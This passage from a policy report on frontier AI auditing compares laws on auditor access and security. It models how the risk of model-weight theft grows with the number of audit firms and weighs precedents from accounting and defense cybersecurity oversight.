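| EU AI Act, Commission evaluation | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate | The Commission can | Confidentiality for everyone involved; "adequate and effective" cybersecurity for authorities | An EU board monitors the institutions' security | No fine for experts; discipline for officials |
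| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | No | "Appropriate" security protocols and a confidentiality agreement | The developer | None in the Code |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Unclear | Whatever the developer imposes | The developer | None for auditors |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | No standard yet; independence rules for registered auditors | The Government Operations Agency | Possible loss of designation or registration |
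| New York RAISE Act | No | No | None | Nobody | None for auditors |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Yes, for large developers | Access to systems; custody unclear | Whatever the developer imposes, plus any licensing rules | The developer and the Commerce Department | Possible loss of licence; broad immunity |
| White House Accord | Promised, not required | No | None that are legally binding | Nobody with legal powers | None |
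| US government testers | No | No | Federal security and secrecy rules | Inspectors general or other independent reviewers | Up to a year in prison and dismissal |
| UK AISI | No | No | Government security policy; official secrets law for some material | Independent reviewers | Discipline; prison in some cases |
| Private UK evaluators | No | No | Contract and general confidentiality law | The developer | Prison if done for a foreign power |

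### What the laws leave out

Illinois requires audits but sets no security standard for auditors, and the FRONTIER bill would do the same unless the Commerce Department added one. The drafters may have assumed that developers will protect their own property. That assumption is mostly safe for trade secrets, because the developer bears the loss, but less safe for a model with dangerous abilities, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. A developer rushing to finish its annual audit might accept more risk than the public would.

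Most of an Illinois audit involves documents, so a strict security standard would need to cover only auditors that hold the weights. The legislature could bar developers from giving an auditor a copy of the weights until an independent team has confirmed that the auditor meets the RAND security level required for that model.

The laws also require confidentiality but not vetting. Article 78 obliges an expert to keep secrets but does not require anyone to check beforehand whether the expert has large debts or a job offer from a rival. Illinois requires a list of the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest, but only in the final report, after those people have seen the material. A foreign intelligence service could use the published names to decide whom to approach, so developers have a good reason to redact the list from the public version.

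The remaining gap is in the evidence, because an auditor can complete an Illinois audit using only documents and interviews. Suppose the developer promises in its framework to release the trillion-parameter model only if it scores below 30% on a test of hazardous biology.

1. The developer's staff run the test and record a score of 26%.
2. A manager approves the release because the score is below the limit.
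3. The auditor reads the framework, the test record and the approval, interviews the manager, and reports that the developer kept its promise.

The people in this example have all told the truth and followed the law, but none of them has fine-tuned the model to see whether the knowledge comes back. The auditor has established only that the developer followed its procedure. This is useful, but it does not answer the biology team's question.

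This kind of audit is also the safest for the developer's secrets, because the auditor never handles the model. The Illinois law encourages it by letting developers require review on their premises and giving auditors no clear right to run tests. The FRONTIER bill would partly correct this for the largest developers, because their verification organisations would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate and describe any limits on their own access. Until a law gives auditors a clear right to test the model on the developer's systems, a developer can meet its legal duty to undergo an audit without letting anyone check whether the hazardous knowledge is gone.

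## Do more audit firms mean more chances of theft?

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year, and other governments may follow. More audits will require more auditors, and a developer has good reason to consider how many of them should have access to its model.

Every firm that stores a copy of the trillion-parameter model adds employees, computers, a cloud provider and an office building, any of which could give a thief a way in. The firm may also bring in subcontractors, such as biology specialists or penetration testers, with their own staff and computers. A thief can study all of these organisations and attack the weakest. Because a single theft is enough, every firm has to keep its copy safe every year.

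### A simple model of the risk

Suppose n firms each hold a copy of the weights, and each independently has a probability p of losing its copy in a given year. The probability that all n firms keep their copies safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies this formula, then adds the developer's own risk of losing the weights, set at 5%. All the inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often auditors or developers lose weights.

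| Firms holding a copy | Yearly risk at each firm | Chance that at least one firm loses it | Chance including the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 7.8% |
| 30 | 1% | 26.0% | 29.7% |

With thirty weak firms, a theft is about six times as likely as with the developer alone. But thirty strong firms are safer than five weak ones, because making each firm ten times as secure reduces the risk more than cutting the number of firms from thirty to five.

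A low average risk can also hide one high-risk firm. If 29 firms each had a risk of 0.1% and the thirtieth had a risk of 10%, the chance of at least one loss would be 12.6%. Without the thirtieth firm, it would be 2.9%.

### What the model leaves out

A spy agency that wants a particular model will choose which firm to attack, whereas the formula treats theft as an accident that happens to firms at random. Suppose the agency can mount one serious operation a year, with a 20% chance of success against a careless firm and 2% against a careful one. Its chance is 2% whether there are five careful firms or thirty, but rises to 20% if there is one careless firm it can target. Adding firms therefore helps this attacker mainly by making it more likely that at least one is careless.

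The formula fits opportunistic thieves better, because they try every target they can find. If a thief scans new websites for exposed keys, as METR suspects its attacker did, each additional auditor with a website is another possible target.

Firms also share suppliers and software. If all thirty weak firms used the same cloud company, and their entire 1% risk came from flaws at that company, the chance of at least one theft would be 1%, not 26%. If half of each firm's risk came from the cloud company and half from its own mistakes, the chance would be about 14%. Shared flaws make thefts rarer, but a thief who finds one can rob every firm at once. That is much worse than robbing one firm if the firms hold models from different developers, but only slightly worse if they all hold the same model, because the first stolen copy causes most of the harm.

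The risk also depends on how long each firm holds the weights, because p is a yearly risk and an audit may last only 20 business days. If thirty weak firms each held a copy for four weeks and then deleted it, the chance of at least one loss would fall from 26% to about 2.3%. That assumes the firms delete every copy and a thief can't prepare before the weights arrive. An intruder who got into an auditor's network in January could wait there for weights that arrive in June.

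In this calculation, n is the number of copies held in separate custody, not the number of registered auditors. California's registry could list a hundred auditors while only two held a copy of the trillion-parameter model, in which case n would be two. If both worked on the developer's servers instead, n would be zero.

Auditors without a copy of the weights still have accounts, and Hurel and colleagues conclude that stolen credentials and access that outlasts an audit increase the threats at every level of access. The same formula can estimate the chance that someone misuses at least one account. A developer should therefore count copies and live accounts separately, and treat a lost copy as much more serious than a misused account.

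### One facility for every auditor

Suppose all the auditors work in one secure facility that holds a single copy of the weights and has a 0.5% yearly risk of theft. Adding the developer's 5% risk brings the total to 5.5%, whether five or thirty firms use the facility.

The number of firms still has some effect, because each firm sends people who might steal the weights. If each firm's team added an independent risk of 0.05%, the total risk of theft would be 5.7% with five firms and 6.9% with thirty. The 6.9% is far below the 29.7% for thirty weak firms with their own copies.

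The drawback of using one facility for every audit is the size of the loss if its security fails. Suppose five developers need audits, and each facility has an independent 0.5% chance of a theft each year. If each model sits in its own facility, the chance of losing at least one in a year is about 2.5%, and the chance of losing all five is about three in a trillion. If all five sit in one facility, the chance of losing any is only 0.5%, but a thief could take them all. If the thief does, both arrangements lose an average of one model every 40 years.

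Whether a few large thefts are better than many small ones depends on the harm. If the main fear is that someone will use a stolen model to make a biological weapon, the first theft may do most of the damage, so fewer thefts are better even if each is larger. The developers might prefer smaller thefts, even if there are more of them, because in a single large theft they could all lose their most valuable property.

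The comparison also assumes that thieves would try no harder to steal five models than one. If extra effort raised the facility's risk from 0.5% to 2.5%, thefts would be as frequent as with five separate facilities, but each would take five models instead of one. The operator could avoid much of this added risk by holding one model at a time. Five ten-week audits would fit into a year, and a break-in would then normally expose only one model.

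Even without a theft, a fire or the discovery of an intruder at a facility could stop every audit at once and leave developers unable to meet an annual legal deadline. A second site would keep audits going but give thieves another target.

### Are auditors riskier than employees?

Developers already trust many of their employees with secrets, and Casper and colleagues argue that enforceable rules could make the risk of leaks from auditors comparable to that from employees. Their main precedent is finance, where auditors undergo confidentiality training, sign contracts with each client, follow common standards and must by law avoid conflicts of interest. Government agencies can punish auditors who misuse what they learn. Casper and colleagues also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites.

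These precedents show that companies and governments can tolerate outside inspectors, but not that inspectors leak as rarely as employees. Casper and colleagues give no leak rates for either group, and individual cases involve both. Scott London, a senior partner at the accounting firm KPMG, went to prison in 2014 for giving a friend confidential client information to trade on, although he had worked under all the rules meant to prevent this. Linwei Ding, who took Google's secrets, was a Google employee.

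The comparison also covers only people and leaves out computer security. An auditor's staff could be as trustworthy as the developer's and still keep the weights on a badly protected server. The comparison is therefore most useful for auditors who work on the developer's own systems.

Even if auditors are as reliable as employees, the risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose 100 employees have access to the weights, each with an independent 0.05% yearly chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 4.9%. Six equally reliable auditors would raise it to 5.2%, and 180 of them, six from each of thirty firms, would raise it to 13.1%. Equal reliability is therefore a good argument for admitting a few auditors, but not for admitting all of them.

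### The danger of too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors because they expect it to provide more kinds of expertise, encourage better methods and avoid a single point of failure. The pool was small in January 2026, when they estimated that nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation, including 15 to 20 at Apollo Research.

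A second auditor can catch what the first missed. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the hazardous biology knowledge has been removed, through incompetence or pressure from the developer. If a second, independent team has the same chance of error, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. Two teams with similar training and methods would make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues call for multiple accredited auditors and assume that at least one is honest and competent.

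A regulator with few auditors may also be unable to punish a bad one. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron, only four firms were left to audit most large companies. Three years later KPMG, one of the four, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors fined it but agreed not to put it on trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of losing another firm. If only two organisations could carry out the biology audit, a regulator might keep using one of them even after a leak.

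When there are fewer audit firms, each collects secrets from more clients, so a break-in at a firm that audited five developers could expose all five. With more firms, developers can split the most sensitive information among them, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for high-assurance audits. In the biology audit, one firm could fine-tune the model while another studied the training recipe. A leak could then happen at more firms, but it would reveal less.

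Adding more audit firms is a poor way to reduce their financial dependence on clients. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep its client happy. Rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor that earned all its income equally from five developers would get 20% from each. If thirty firms competed for the same five developers, many would have one client or none and would be even more dependent.

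Firms could reduce this dependence by taking on other work, but changing who pays them would address it more directly. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, funds run by regulators and an industry levy as possible sources of payment. They do not recommend one yet because there is little evidence of how well the alternatives work.

### Should governments run the most sensitive tests?

Giving the riskiest work to public bodies is one way to limit how many organizations hold the weights. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compare nine audit regimes and recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially grey-box and white-box ones. Their reasons are the risks of advanced AI, the sensitivity of the information, and the high cost of checking developers' claims. They think private firms, under public oversight, may be more efficient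 at black-box tests and at audits of governance and security.

Under this arrangement, a body such as the UK's AISI would do the fine-tuning in the biology audit, and private firms would test prompts and check whether the developer had followed its own rules. Besides having clearances and intelligence links, a government institute does not depend on fees from developers.

The institute would need enough expertise to do more than approve the developer's work. Brundage and colleagues warn that governments often cannot match private salaries, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator had largely left Boeing to certify the aircraft itself, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues therefore prefer private auditors under public supervision, although they expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement.

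Governments could also lose model weights to theft, as they have lost other secrets. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. The following year, attackers used one of these tools to spread WannaCry, malware that disrupted hospitals across England.

Testing by public bodies could also require several copies. The international network of AI safety institutes that governments set up in 2024 began with ten members, including the European Commission. If each wanted its own copy, the chance of at least one theft would be about 1% with a 0.1% risk at each institute, and 9.6% with a 1% risk. Joint tests in one place would avoid the need for separate copies, if the governments trusted the host.

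### Who would audit the auditors?

If the weakest firm matters most, someone has to find it and exclude it. After the Enron accounting scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that registers the auditors of listed companies, sets standards for them, inspects their work and can ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This body could pay more than a government agency and act faster, but a government would give final approval to its standards. Several governments could appoint board members, many from outside both AI and auditing, so that no one country or industry controls it. A separate accreditation programme would certify basic competence and specialist skills, such as biosecurity.

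They suggest accrediting organisations based on their qualified staff and quality management systems. A firm could do well on both and still be unable to protect model weights, so the programme would also need a security test. For firms that hold a copy, that test should include an attempted break-in by an outside team. The overseer could also keep a list of every copy auditors hold and refuse to allow another when an existing one would do.

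Overseers can also leak confidential information. Brundage and colleagues mention that one way to check an audit is to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. In the biology audit, a second group would then have to restore the hazardous knowledge. Current and former PCAOB staff gave KPMG confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for using this information and for cheating in staff exams.

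According to Brundage and colleagues, PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found auditors following checklists without looking hard for deeper problems. Inspections can therefore expose poor work without stopping it.

### A working scheme for security assessors

The US Defense Department already uses private firms to check other companies' security. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers contractors that handle sensitive government information. Level 2 consists of the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, which RAND includes in its list for SL3. Most contractors at this level need a certificate from an authorised assessor firm.

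Assessor firms must pass a foreign ownership check, put assessment staff through background investigations, and sign a code of conduct. A Defense Department team must also assess the firm's own systems against the Level 2 requirements. The AI laws passed in 2026 have no requirement like this last one, which addresses the risk that an assessor will be less secure than its clients.

The checks on assessor firms have not always worked. The department's inspector general reviewed 11 firms and found that officials had made sure they met ten of the 12 entry requirements before authorising them (DoD OIG, 2025). But the Cyber AB, the private body that authorises assessors, had authorised two firms without making sure that signed agreements and codes of conduct were on file, and four without verifying that their quality leads held the right certificates. DoD OIG recommended that the Cyber AB check,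 within 30 days, the employment status of certified assessors and quality leads at every firm it had already authorised.

These were paperwork failures, and the inspector general did not report that any of the firms had leaked information. But an accreditor that does not know who works for a firm cannot tell which of its workers the firm has vetted.

The scheme may also be short of assessors. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that there were 103 authorised firms in 2026, when about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification. Certificates last three years, so if every contractor needed an outside assessment, each firm would have to complete about 260 a year, or five a week.

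GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, found that the department had not documented how it would cope with a shortage of private assessors. Officials replied that leaders could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the scheme. An AI regulator that demanded SL4 from every auditor would also be tempted to issue frequent waivers if almost nobody qualified.

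Some compliance companies dispute the shortage of assessors. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, calculates that 759 certified assessors were available in March 2026, when firms issued only about 178 new certificates. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026) counts a total of 1,717 certificates issued by July and attributes the slow progress to unprepared contractors. Both companies profit when contractors pay for help preparing, but their figures suggest that assessors had time to spare.

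AI audits need far fewer firms because there are only a handful of frontier developers. FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services, is a closer comparison in size, and has long relied on a few dozen accredited assessors. With so few auditors, a government team could test every firm that wanted to hold weights instead of relying on an accreditor's documents.

### How many firms for the biology audit?

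Developers and supporters of deeper audits have not published the number of firms they would accept. The table infers it from their arguments.

| Position | Who would fine-tune the model? | What would other firms do? | Copies outside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious developer | One team that it already knows, on its own servers | Little or nothing | None |
| Supporter of a large audit market | Two teams from a pool of ten or more accredited firms | Specialist tasks with limited access | None, or one in a shared facility |
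| Supporter of public testing | A government institute | Test prompts and check governance | None, or one at the institute |

The positions on the weights themselves are close. Neither Brundage and colleagues nor Casper and colleagues propose anything like the frightening example of thirty firms each holding a copy.

The harder disagreement is over who chooses the auditors. A pool of ten firms gives the public little protection if the developer always hires the same friendly one. The overseer could draw up a shortlist of firms that have passed the security test. The developer would choose one team from the list and the overseer would choose the other.

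The two teams could work one after the other on the developer's servers. The second team would start from the original unlearned model and would not see the first team's results. Only one team at a time would have an account that could reach a model with restored knowledge. No auditor would hold the weights, so on the illustrative figures the chance of losing a copy would stay at 5%, apart from the small risk that a member of either team stole one. The other accredited firms could compete for the next audit without adding to the risk of this one.

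If the developer refused to allow fine-tuning on its servers, both teams could use a single copy in a government or shared facility. If the risk of theft at that facility were 0.1% to 0.5% a year, the total yearly risk would rise to between 5.1% and 5.5%. A developer that found the added risk unacceptable could avoid it by letting the auditors fine-tune the model on its own servers.
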